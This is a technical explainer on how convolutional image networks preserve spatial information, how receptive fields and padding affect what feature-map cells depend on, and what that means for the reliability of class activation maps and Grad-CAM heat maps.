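# How convolutional networks preserve spatial information, and how it is used to locate what drives their decisions

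## How a convolutional network keeps track of position

People use convolutional neural networks mostly on images, for instance to name the object in a photograph or flag a tumour in a scan. The network passes the image through a series of layers, most of which output a grid that is coarser than the image but has the same layout. Each number in a grid therefore has a row and a column that correspond to a region of the image. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this correspondence to draw coloured overlays that mark the regions behind a network's decision. An overlay's reliability depends on every step in producing it from the image, starting with how the network forms the grids.

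### Images, filters and feature maps

A convolutional network receives an image as grids of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three grids, one each for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. LeCun (2010) calls these grids feature maps, a name also used for the grids inside the network. The shared name fits because a convolutional layer processes pixels and the output of an earlier layer in the same way.

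The layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three positions high and three wide, with a separate set of weights for each grid in the input. It places a filter over one position, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and writes the result into the matching position of a new grid. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a black-and-white image where black is 0 and white is 1, this filter gives 0 over a patch of even grey, 3 where black on the left meets white on the right, and −3 where white on the left meets black on the right. Most networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero, so this filter responds to the first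 kind of edge but not the second. In a real network, the weights are learned during training rather than chosen by hand.

One such learned detector, applied at every position, is a channel, and the grid of numbers it produces for an image is its feature map. A layer has many channels, and their feature maps lie in register, one on top of another. A cell is one position in that stack, holding one number per channel. For channel $c$ at position $x$ the calculation is

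$$a_c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_k \sum_u w_{c,k}(u)\, f_k(x+u)\Big)$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th grid of the input, $u$ runs over the positions in the filter relative to its centre, $w$ are the weights and $b$ is the bias.

### From 224 pixels to seven cells

Most networks shrink their grids between input and output, partly through stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. With a stride of 2, the filter skips every other position, so the output is half as wide and half as high. Pooling layers also shrink grids. A max-pooling layer slides a window over each feature map, usually with a stride of 2, and keeps only the largest number in each window.

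*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network halves its grid five times.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Image pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224 | 3 | 1×1 |
| First convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 | 2×2 |
| Max pooling and second stage | 56×56 | 256 | 4×4 |
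| Third stage | 28×28 | 512 | 8×8 |
| Fourth stage | 14×14 | 1,024 | 16×16 |
| Fifth stage | 7×7 | 2,048 | 32×32 |
| Global average pooling | 1×1 | 2,048 | whole image |

The last grid still holds 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as the photograph, but the number of positions has fallen from 50,176 to 49. Each position now has 2,048 channels, compared with three in the photograph. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the same part of the photograph, with the top-left cell matching the top-left patch, although each cell also responds to pixels well outside its patch.

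A ResNet also has shortcuts, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, channel by channel and cell by cell. These shortcuts preserve the spatial layout. Cohen and Welling (2016) note in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that if two feature maps both move with the image, so does their sum.

### Why the maps move with the image, and when they fail to

The formula above shows why a feature map moves with the image. The position $x$ appears on the right-hand side only inside $f_k$, and the weights and bias are the same everywhere. Shifting the input by $t$ replaces $f_k(x+u)$ with $f_k(x+u-t)$, so the output at $x$ becomes what the output at $x-t$ used to be. The whole feature map moves by $t$ and is otherwise unchanged. This property is called shift-equivariance. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that convolutional layers are not shift-invariant, which would mean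 that the output stayed the same wherever the object was.

The argument assumes a stride of 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example of what a larger stride does. Keeping the larger number from each non-overlapping pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one step, with the end wrapped round to the start, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the pattern disappears. Zhang splits max pooling into two operations. Taking the maximum at every position is harmless, but discarding every second result causes the problem, because which results remain depends on where the pattern falls.

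He then measured how closely the feature maps inside VGG, an older and simpler design than ResNet, follow shifts of the image, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. For every possible shift, he compared the shifted feature maps of the original image with the feature maps of the shifted image, wrapping the images round at the edges so that nothing dropped out of view. The two matched exactly up to the first pooling step. After it, they matched only for shifts in multiples of two pixels, and each further pooling step doubled that multiple. By the same reasoning, the final 7×7 grid of ResNet-50 follows the image exactly only for shifts in multiples of 32 pixels, edge effects aside. A shift of ten pixels changes the values in the grid because the grid cannot move by about a third of a cell.

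Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, shifted ImageNet photographs at random by up to 8 pixels, which a person would hardly notice, and found that an 18-layer ResNet predicted the same class 89.5% of the time. Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map slightly before discarding positions. In the toy example, one result becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the other becomes 0.75 throughout, so they are closer but still differ. On ResNet-50, his strongest blur raised the consistency of its predictions by 2.1 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy.

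Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, use the image to determine which positions the network keeps. With small changes to the padding (the extra values that a layer adds around the border of its input), they report classifications that stay the same under shifts 100% of the time. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) points out that such methods stabilise the classification without ensuring that the internal feature maps shift correctly. Heat maps are made from these feature maps, so they may not shift correctly either.

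### Where the grid ends

After its last convolution, ResNet-50 applies global average pooling, which replaces each of the 2,048 feature maps with the average of its 49 cells. A final layer then computes a score, or logit, for each of 1,000 classes by taking a weighted sum of these averages with learned weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Many heat-map methods also use gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to some number in the network is the change in the score divided by the small change in that number that caused it. For example, if raising one cell's value by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, the gradient there is 2. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the cells. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a widely used heat-map method, takes gradients of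 the class score before the softmax. This matters because the softmax turns scores into probabilities that each depend on every class, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell.

Older networks end in fully connected layers instead. In the 19-layer version of VGG, the last grid is 7×7 with 512 channels, and its 25,088 numbers feed a fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs. Each output has a separate weight for every input. The outputs don't correspond to positions in the image, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling them and reordering the next layer's weights to match would give exactly the same class scores.

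Global average pooling also produces a list, but it has no weights of its own and treats all 49 positions alike. Only an average and a weighted sum separate the last grid from the class score, so it is easy to work back from the score to the grid. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, depends on this.

### Two claims about position

Many people, including Selvaraju and colleagues, say that convolutional layers "preserve spatial information" and that fully connected layers lose it. The phrase combines two claims. The first is that an object's position can be worked out from the network's internal numbers. The second is that information about position stays in the same place on the grid, so that the cell at a given row and column describes the image patch at that row and column. A heat map relies on the second claim, which can be false even when the first is true.

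Islam and colleagues showed that information about position can remain after global average pooling. They pasted a small photograph into one square of a black canvas and trained an 18-layer ResNet ending in global average pooling to report which square it was. If averaging removed all information about position, the network could only guess, but it scored 100% on canvases of 9, 25 and 49 squares. When they randomly shuffled the averaged channels before a final layer, accuracy on the largest canvas fell to 21.4%, because position was encoded in which channels were active and how strongly. They could also read position from a frozen ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, so the effect does not depend on training a network to report locations.

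The result is also hard to reconcile with the simple account of shift-equivariance. If a network's maps shifted exactly with the image, their averages would be the same for every square and would contain no information about position. The same group had earlier attributed much of this information to the zeros that networks commonly add around the border of each grid, which make the border recognisable. But in this experiment, two other kinds of padding gave the same perfect scores.

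That sort of position information can't be overlaid on a photograph, because a list of channels has no rows or columns, so finding it is no evidence for the second claim. Shift-equivariance doesn't establish that claim either. A detector that always fired three cells to the left of a dog would be shift-equivariant, because its response would move with the dog and stay three cells off. Whether the response lines up with the object depends on which pixels affect the cell.

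### Why the last convolutional layer

Since every convolutional layer has a grid, a heat map could start from any of them, but it usually starts from the last. Selvaraju and colleagues gave the usual reason for this choice. Early layers respond to edges, while deeper layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and the grid disappears in the fully connected layers. They therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information".

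This is a premise, and they give little support for it. They drew Grad-CAM maps for a single class, "tiger cat", from successive layers of two networks, and judged by eye that the maps located the cat less well as the layers got closer to the input. Using the last convolutional layer also has a drawback. In their version of VGG, its grid is only 14×14, and they suggest this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

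### Heat maps and what makes one good

A heat map is an image-sized picture that colours regions by their estimated importance to a decision. To make one from a 7×7 grid, a method assigns a number to each cell, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation (upsampling), and lays the colours over the photograph. Interpolation makes the contours smooth, but the whole map is computed from only 49 numbers. Choosing those numbers is a form of attribution, which means dividing a network's output among its inputs or internal cells.

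The main methods were published within about four years. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman coloured each pixel by the gradient of the class score, and Lin, Chen and Yan proposed global average pooling. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) covered one patch of an image after another and recorded how far the score fell. They also projected internal activations back to the pixels, a technique that Springenberg and colleagues soon modified into guided backpropagation. The pixel-level pictures were sharp, but Selvaraju and colleagues complain that they looked nearly the same for every class. Oquab and colleagues (2015) located objects with a network trained only on whole-image labels. Class activation mapping (Zhou and colleagues, 2016) produced a separate map for each class, but it required rebuilding and retraining any network that ended in fully connected layers. Grad-CAM, a preprint in 2016 and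 a conference paper in 2017, used gradients to remove that requirement.

From the start, researchers judged these maps by two standards that are easy to confuse. Localisation is how well a map overlaps the object or lesion that people have marked. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with human-drawn boxes. Counting only the network's first guess at the class, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 failed on 56.5% of images, against 57.2% for class activation mapping. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used, whether or not that was sensible. To test it, they masked patches of the image and checked whether the patches that most changed the class score were the ones the map had highlighted. The rank correlation was higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for class activation mapping (0.208), but both were low, since 1 would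 be perfect agreement.

A good result on one standard does not imply a good result on the other. Someone who outlined the main object in every photograph, without consulting the network, would do very well on localisation. The opposite happened when Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses. Its maps highlighted faces and hair, whereas a person would have looked for a stethoscope or a white coat. The network had in fact learned a gender stereotype from its training pictures and was misclassifying female doctors as nurses.

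## Which part of the image a feature-map cell depends on

A heat map made from ResNet-50's 7×7 grid is misleading unless each cell's values come mainly from the 32-pixel-wide patch beneath it. The network's design determines which pixels can affect a cell, but how strongly each pixel affects it depends on the learned weights and the image.

### Counting the pixels that can reach a cell

The set of input pixels that can affect a cell is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, find its width by working backwards from the cell to the image. Let $r_l$ be the number of positions, counted along one row, in the output of layer $l$ that feed into the cell. At the last layer this is just the cell itself, so $r_L = 1$. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ positions wide and a stride of $s_l$, then

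$$r_{l-1} = s_l \, r_l + k_l - s_l$$

Neighbouring outputs come from filter windows that start $s_l$ positions apart, so the first and last of $r_l$ consecutive windows start $s_l(r_l - 1)$ positions apart. Adding the last window's width, $k_l$, gives a total span of $s_l(r_l - 1) + k_l$ positions.

In a network with a 3×3 convolution, a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2, and another 3×3 convolution, one cell of the final grid depends on 3 positions of the pooled grid along each axis. Those depend on 2·3 + 2 − 2 = 6 positions of the grid before pooling, and those on 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 pixels. The receptive field is therefore 8 by 8 pixels, whereas the two convolutions alone would give 5 by 5. Of the three extra pixels along each axis, one comes from the pooling window and two come from the last convolution, where each step now spans two pixels instead of one.

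Because of this doubling, receptive fields grow quickly in real networks. For the versions in the TF-Slim model library, Araujo and his co-authors give receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. These networks usually take images 224 pixels wide. In VGG-16, the last three convolutions account for 96 of the 212 pixels, because adjacent cells there are 16 image pixels apart. In a network with shortcuts, several paths lead from the image to a cell, and the cell's receptive field is the largest among those paths.

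The same paper shows where the field lies. With pixels and cells both numbered from 0, the field of cell $u$ has its centre at

$$c = -P + uS + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

where $r$ is the width of the field, $S$ is the product of all the strides, and $P$ is the total padding on the left, measured in image pixels. For VGG-16, $S$ is 32 and $P$ is 90, which puts the centres at 15.5, 47.5 and so on, exactly in the middle of the 32-pixel patches. The field of the first cell runs from −90 to 121. It covers the first 122 pixels of a row, and the rest is padding, so the corner cells of VGG-16 cannot depend on the far side of the picture.

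ResNet-50 has the same $S$, but $P$ is 239. Its first receptive field runs from −239 to 243 and its last from −47 to 435, so both include every pixel from 0 to 223. Each of the 49 cells can therefore depend on the entire photograph, and the receptive field doesn't narrow down where a cell's information comes from. The fields are centred on pixels 2, 34, 66 and so on along each axis, about 13 pixels to the left of and above the middle of each patch. Ordinary upsampling puts the cell's value in the middle of the patch, though some upsampling rules take the receptive field into account.

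### How influence falls off from the centre

Many of the pixels that can affect a cell have very little influence on it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. They called the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field.

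Their derivation starts with a stripped-down network that has $n$ convolutional layers, one channel, a stride of 1, no ReLU, and filters $k$ positions wide whose weights are all equal. A pixel's influence is then proportional to the number of paths from the pixel to the cell. In a layer with filters three positions wide, a path can move one position to the left, stay in place, or move one to the right. Following a path through $n$ layers is like taking a random walk of $n$ steps, so the influence at each distance from the centre follows the distribution of the walk's end point. By the central limit theorem this is close to a Gaussian bell curve when $n$ is large. One step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$ and the variances of the steps add up, so the standard deviation of the curve is

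$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The full receptive field is $n(k-1)+1$ wide, which grows linearly with $n$. The effective field's width grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so it covers a smaller fraction of the full field as layers are added.

With 24 layers of 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide. Along one row, a path from the image to the cell can move one pixel left, one pixel right or not at all at each layer, so there are 3²⁴ paths, or about 282 billion. About 28 billion of them start at the centre pixel, and only one starts at each end pixel. Each step has a variance of 2/3, so 24 steps have a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 pixels. In two dimensions, the central 17×17 pixels make up 12% of the field's area but account for more than 90% of the influence on the cell. With 96 layers, the field would be 193 pixels wide, but the standard deviation would be only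 8 pixels.

Real networks have unequal weights. Luo and colleagues showed that if the weights are random with an average of zero, the gradients also average zero, but their variance spreads through the layers exactly as the influence does in the equal-weight case. Adding ReLUs requires assuming that their on-off pattern is independent of the weights and of the gradients from later layers. They checked the theory on artificial networks of different depths, counting a pixel as part of the effective field if it had more than about 4.5% of the central pixel's influence. On a log scale, the size of the effective field grew with depth with a slope of 0.56, compared with 0.5 in theory, and its share of the full field fell with a slope of −0.43, compared with −0.5.

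Strides widen the effective field, as they do the full one, by making later steps of the walk cover more pixels. After two layers with a stride of 2, each step covers four pixels and adds 16 times as much variance. When Luo and colleagues gave 3 layers of a 15-layer network a stride of 2, the effective field became much larger. Shortcuts make the effective field smaller, since a path that takes one skips a block of layers without moving sideways.

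Training enlarges the effective receptive field. The group trained a ResNet with no downsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. The network's receptive field was 74 pixels wide, but at the start of training its effective field covered only part of the image. By the end, the effective field had grown considerably but still did not fill the image. A second ResNet, trained to label every part of a street scene, had a receptive field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150.

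These measurements partly support the heat map, because influence peaks at the centre of the field. But neighbouring cells in the street-scene network are 16 pixels apart, so with an effective field of 150 pixels, the colour over one patch reflects evidence from a region more than nine patches wide. The measurements are also averages, while the gradient for a given cell varies with the image, so a cell may depend on a distant region in some photographs but not others.

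### Switching off one cell at a time

Zhang and Günther (2026) studied individual cells in individual images using FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation). The method adapts a technique that Günther and others had developed for adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to alter a network's output. The researchers chose one cell of the 7×7 grid and added up the absolute values of its channels. They computed how this sum depended on each pixel and changed the image slightly to make the sum smaller. They did this 500 times, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 at each step. They interpreted the pixels that had changed most by the end as the ones holding the information the cell depended on. To get a picture for each cell, they blurred the changes with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels and scaled the result so that its brightest point was 1.

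In Zhang and Günther's example for ResNet-101, a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a compact part of the animal, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. They also tested three face-recognition networks of increasing depth on a face in profile. In the shallowest, the cells in the top row depended roughly on the corresponding areas of the image. In the networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in that row depended on the middle of the face instead. Zhang and Günther conclude that the maps produced by Grad-CAM and related methods are unreliable because these methods rely on a match between cells and pixels that does not hold in deep networks.

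If a cell depends on a wide region centred beneath it, the heat map is blurry but roughly in the right place. If the region is somewhere else, the map highlights the wrong part of the image. The first problem is expected from the effective receptive field. Only the face networks clearly show the second, which has a partial explanation that has little to do with what those networks learned. About half the receptive field of a top-row cell lies above the image, where there are no pixels to change, so any changes that affect the cell must lie further down. This effect is stronger for wider fields. However, it can't explain a region whose brightest point has moved to the middle of the face, because influence should still be strongest next to the cell.

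The face networks also differ from image classifiers in two ways that might matter. They flatten the last grid into a list rather than averaging it, so later layers can treat each position differently. The researchers aligned the faces before the networks processed them, so a given part of the face is nearly always in the same place. A network can exploit that regularity, and the displacement might be weaker in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

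The evidence about cells consists entirely of pictures. Zhang and Günther show results for all 49 cells in three image classifiers and three face networks, but only for a few images. They do not report the average distance between the regions and their cells, which would be easy to compute over thousands of photographs. Because they scaled every picture to the same maximum brightness, a cell that hardly responds to anything looks as active as one that responds strongly. They note that, in their maps for whole classes, going beyond 300 steps mainly adds highlights in the background, and they used 500. Silencing a cell also doesn't necessarily reveal what had activated it, because a new pattern elsewhere in the image might suppress it too. The pictures are good evidence that some cells in deep networks depend on pixels far outside their patches, but they don't show how often this makes a heat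 map misleading.

### How training discards exact positions

A cell that depends only on the area beneath it may not record where in that area something is. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) report in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* that training tends to remove this detail. They warped images slightly, as if printed on a rubber sheet, and divided the resulting change in each layer's output by the change caused by random noise of the same size. In trained networks this ratio falls from layer to layer, so deeper layers respond less to small displacements relative to noise. The ratio does not fall this way in untrained networks. Across many networks, those with a lower ratio in the final output also tended to make fewer errors on test images.

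A network can lose information about position in two ways. In spatial pooling, it averages over neighbouring positions. A convolutional layer does this whenever the weights within a filter are nearly equal, even where the network has no pooling layer. In channel pooling, a layer combines channels that detect shifted, rotated or stretched versions of the same pattern, so its output is the same whichever version is present.

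To separate the effects of channel pooling and spatial pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers but left the filters unchanged. This breaks only channel pooling. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, sensitivity to warping still fell with depth after the rewiring, but less than before, so both kinds of pooling contributed to the fall. Training also made the filters smoother, and so closer to plain averaging, in layers 2 to 6 of an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and in every layer except the first of the network trained on ImageNet.

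They also built a toy problem that shows what spatial information is lost. Each image is a row of pixels with only two lit, and the network must determine whether both are in the same block. Suppose every layer sums non-overlapping pairs of positions. After five layers, each cell holds the number of lit pixels in a window 32 pixels wide. Moving a lit pixel by one position changes the cell's value only if the pixel crosses the edge of the window, which happens about once in 32 moves. The grid still shows which window the pixel is in, but not where in the window it is.

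In a version with a stride of 1, the windows overlap and the signal from each pixel spreads like the random walk described above, with a width that grows as the square root of the number of layers. Sensitivity to small displacements falls in proportion to the square of that width. This theory is based on the toy tasks, and networks trained on photographs are more complicated and also pool channels. But the correlation with accuracy is a problem for heat maps. If a network classifies better because it is less sensitive to small displacements, better classifiers will tend to hold less precise information about where things are.

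### How the border gives position away

Convolutional networks discard exact positions within the region a cell depends on, but they also pick up information about position from the image border. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, pasted the same patch into the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image and trained a network with a single 5×5 filter to tell the two apart. The network classified the images perfectly, even though it kept only the largest value in the resulting feature map, which should have removed all information about position.

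For example, a filter three positions wide whose only non-zero weight is on the right copies every pixel one position to the left. A bright pixel in the last column moves inwards, but one in the first column disappears because it would land outside the grid, where the layer computes no output. The largest value in the feature map therefore depends on which side the pixel was on.

Stacking layers carries this effect further into the image. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the task with larger networks and put increasingly wide black borders around the image. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach every part of a normal photograph. Networks trained from scratch on the task worked with the widest borders, but filters trained only to classify ImageNet photographs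 also did better than random ones. To prevent the effect, Kayhan and van Gemert recommend padding each grid with enough zeros that every weight in a filter passes over every pixel, including those at the edge.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether position could be recovered from networks that had not been trained to predict it. They froze a VGG-16 and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, fed the feature maps from five depths into one small convolutional layer, and trained only that layer. Its target was the same for every photograph, an image whose brightness changes steadily from one side to the other. On new photographs, the rank correlation between output and target was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152. When the small layer received the photographs directly, the correlation was 0.012. On plain white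 images, which contain no clues to position, ResNet-152 reached 0.994. Deeper feature maps held more position information, with a correlation of 0.101 using only the first block of VGG-16 and 0.657 using only the fifth.

The researchers traced the effect to zero padding. When they removed it from VGG-16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so part of the drop may come from general damage to its features. They also trained VGG-16 from scratch without padding to label the parts of an image. It scored 12.3% on overlap with the correct regions, compared with 23.1% with padding.

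Researchers disagree about whether convolutions without padding can encode position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, write that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". Kayhan and van Gemert come close to the opposite view, that position is easiest to exploit in unpadded convolutions. They count how many times a filter uses each pixel. A filter five positions wide uses a pixel in the middle of a row five times, but it uses the outermost pixel only three times with zero padding and once without padding.

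The two claims may concern different situations. If the image is uniform and the network uses no padding, every cell receives the same input and has the same values, so those values contain no information about position. Padding creates differences between cells even in a uniform image. If the image contains an object, even a network without padding can respond differently when the object is close to the edge, because fewer filter positions cover it there.

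A cell's values depend on its distance from the edge of the picture as well as on what the picture shows. In a heat map, two identical objects in one photograph can get different colours because one is nearer the edge, and cropping the photograph can change the colours of objects that remain in view.

### Limiting the receptive field by design

A network can be designed so that each cell depends only on a small, known patch of the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. They built versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. These networks, called BagNets, compute class scores for each patch separately and average them over the image, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the decision.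 The averaging also means that a heat map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed.

On ImageNet, at least, small patches are enough for most of the accuracy. Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. With patches of 17 pixels, a BagNet was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet, an influential network from 2012 with a receptive field of 195 pixels. With 33 pixels it was right 87.6% of the time, compared with the 90.1% they report for an ordinary VGG-16. Later in 2019, Araujo and his co-authors reported that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the receptive field, and they suspected that large fields are necessary for recognising objects. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing around 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink their grids less.

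Knowing exactly which patches mattered revealed that the BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people photograph themselves holding their catch. The networks also identified book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts. Zero padding remains a weakness. In Kayhan and van Gemert's test, a BagNet with 33-pixel patches could also tell the two corners apart, but only near the border.

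Brendel and Bethge measured how local ordinary networks are by comparing them with BagNets. They covered patches of an image one at a time, added up the changes in the class score, and compared this sum with the change when they covered all the patches at once. In a BagNet the two are equal as long as the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart, even though its receptive field is 212 pixels wide. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted more, so the decision split less into separate contributions from separate places. This quantitative result agrees with Zhang and Günther's pictures, although it concerns the class score rather than single cells.

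## How class activation mapping splits a class score over positions

Class activation mapping calculates exactly how much each of the 49 cells in ResNet-50's last grid contributed to a class score, as can also be done for a BagNet's patches. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a 2015 preprint that became a conference paper in 2016.

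### Swapping the average and the weighted sum

Let $A_k(x)$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $x$ of the last grid, $N$ the number of cells, $w_k^c$ the weight that the final layer gives channel $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ the bias for that class. The network averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Both steps are linear, so doing them in the opposite order gives the same class score $S_c$:

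$$\begin{aligned} S_c &= b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_x A_k(x)\Big) \\ &= b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x)\Big) \end{aligned}$$

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the class activation map. It gives each cell a score for the class, and the network's class score is the average of these cell scores plus the bias. Zhou and colleagues add up the cell scores instead of averaging them, which only multiplies the map by a constant. They also set the bias to zero because it made little difference to classification.

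The weights differ between classes, so the maps do too. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

### A worked example

Take a 2×2 grid with two channels, whose weights for some class are 3 and −1. The bias is zero.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map (3 × channel 1 − channel 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
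| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| **Average** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The network computes the class score from the two averages, as 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. The average of the map is (12 − 8)/4, which is also 1. The top-left cell raised the score by 3 and the bottom-right cell lowered it by 2.

Many programs set negative values to zero before colouring the map. This leaves 12 and three zeros, which average 3 instead of 1. If channel 2 had a value of 400 in the bottom-right cell instead of 8, the class score would be −97, but the map would look the same. The map therefore shows where the support for a class is, but not whether the evidence against it was stronger.

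Other programs rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the example, −8 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1, but the two cells that contributed nothing become 0.4 and get a colour from the middle of the scale. A colour scale centred on zero, with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, avoids both problems.

### What the identity guarantees

The identity divides the class score exactly among the cells of the last grid, but not among pixels, because a cell's value can depend on pixels far outside the image patch beneath it.

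*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) points out a further limit. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose we add 2 to the weight of channel 2 for every class in the example. Since that channel's average is 2, every class score rises by 4 and the network's predictions stay the same. But the channel's weight for our class is now 1 instead of −1, so the bottom-right cell changes from −8 to 8, and what counted as evidence against the class now counts as evidence for it. Both maps divide their class scores correctly, and we can't use the network's predictions to determine which map is right.

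In practice, training limits this freedom. Ordinary gradient descent with a softmax changes a channel's weights by amounts that add up to zero across the classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls their average towards zero. A positive weight then means roughly that the channel adds more to this class's score than to the average class's. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the ambiguity, because the amount added to both cancels. Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map, for example, shows which cells contributed more to the "dog" score than to the "cat" score.

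Oh and Noh's remedy is to train a second output layer, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and draw the map from its weights. The original layer still classifies the image, so the map explains the second layer's scores rather than the classification. This may be acceptable for finding objects but is a drawback for explaining the network.

### Which networks qualify

The derivation requires a network that applies global average pooling after the last convolutional layer and then computes the scores with a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call this the "CAM architecture". ResNet-50 has this architecture, so its maps can be computed without retraining. The method also works for outputs other than object classes. Zhou and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the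 averaged channels to recognise actions, and the resulting maps highlighted the mop in pictures of people cleaning floors.

Adding a hidden layer with a ReLU between the averages and the scores breaks the exact split over positions, because the cells' contributions no longer add up to the score. Global max pooling breaks it too, since the largest value in a feature map is not an average over cells. Class activation mapping can't be applied to networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG and AlexNet, without modifying them. Grad-CAM works on these networks unmodified, but its map generally doesn't divide the score exactly over positions.

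### Locating objects in ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues modified the classifiers AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet by removing the fully connected layers and some of the later pooling and convolutional layers, which left grids of 13×13 or 14×14 cells. They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the networks further on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. These changes raised the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error rate down to 44.9%.

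To turn a map into a box, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counted as correct if the class was right and the area shared by this box and a human-drawn one was at least half the area they covered together. The network could make five guesses per image.

| Network | Trained with boxes? | Localisation error on test images |
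|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| Rebuilt GoogLeNet, class activation maps, several boxes per class | No | 37.1% |
| Rebuilt GoogLeNet, class activation maps | No | 42.9% |
| Pixel gradients | No | 46.4% |

The paper's abstract compares the 37.1% error with AlexNet's 34.2% and calls the results "remarkably close". This comparison makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. AlexNet was a much weaker network than GoogLeNet, which reached 26.7% when trained with boxes. The 37.1% also depends on using the five guesses for only three classes, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images, for which they had human-drawn boxes. With one box per class, the error was 42.9%, about 16 points worse than the same family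 of network trained with boxes.

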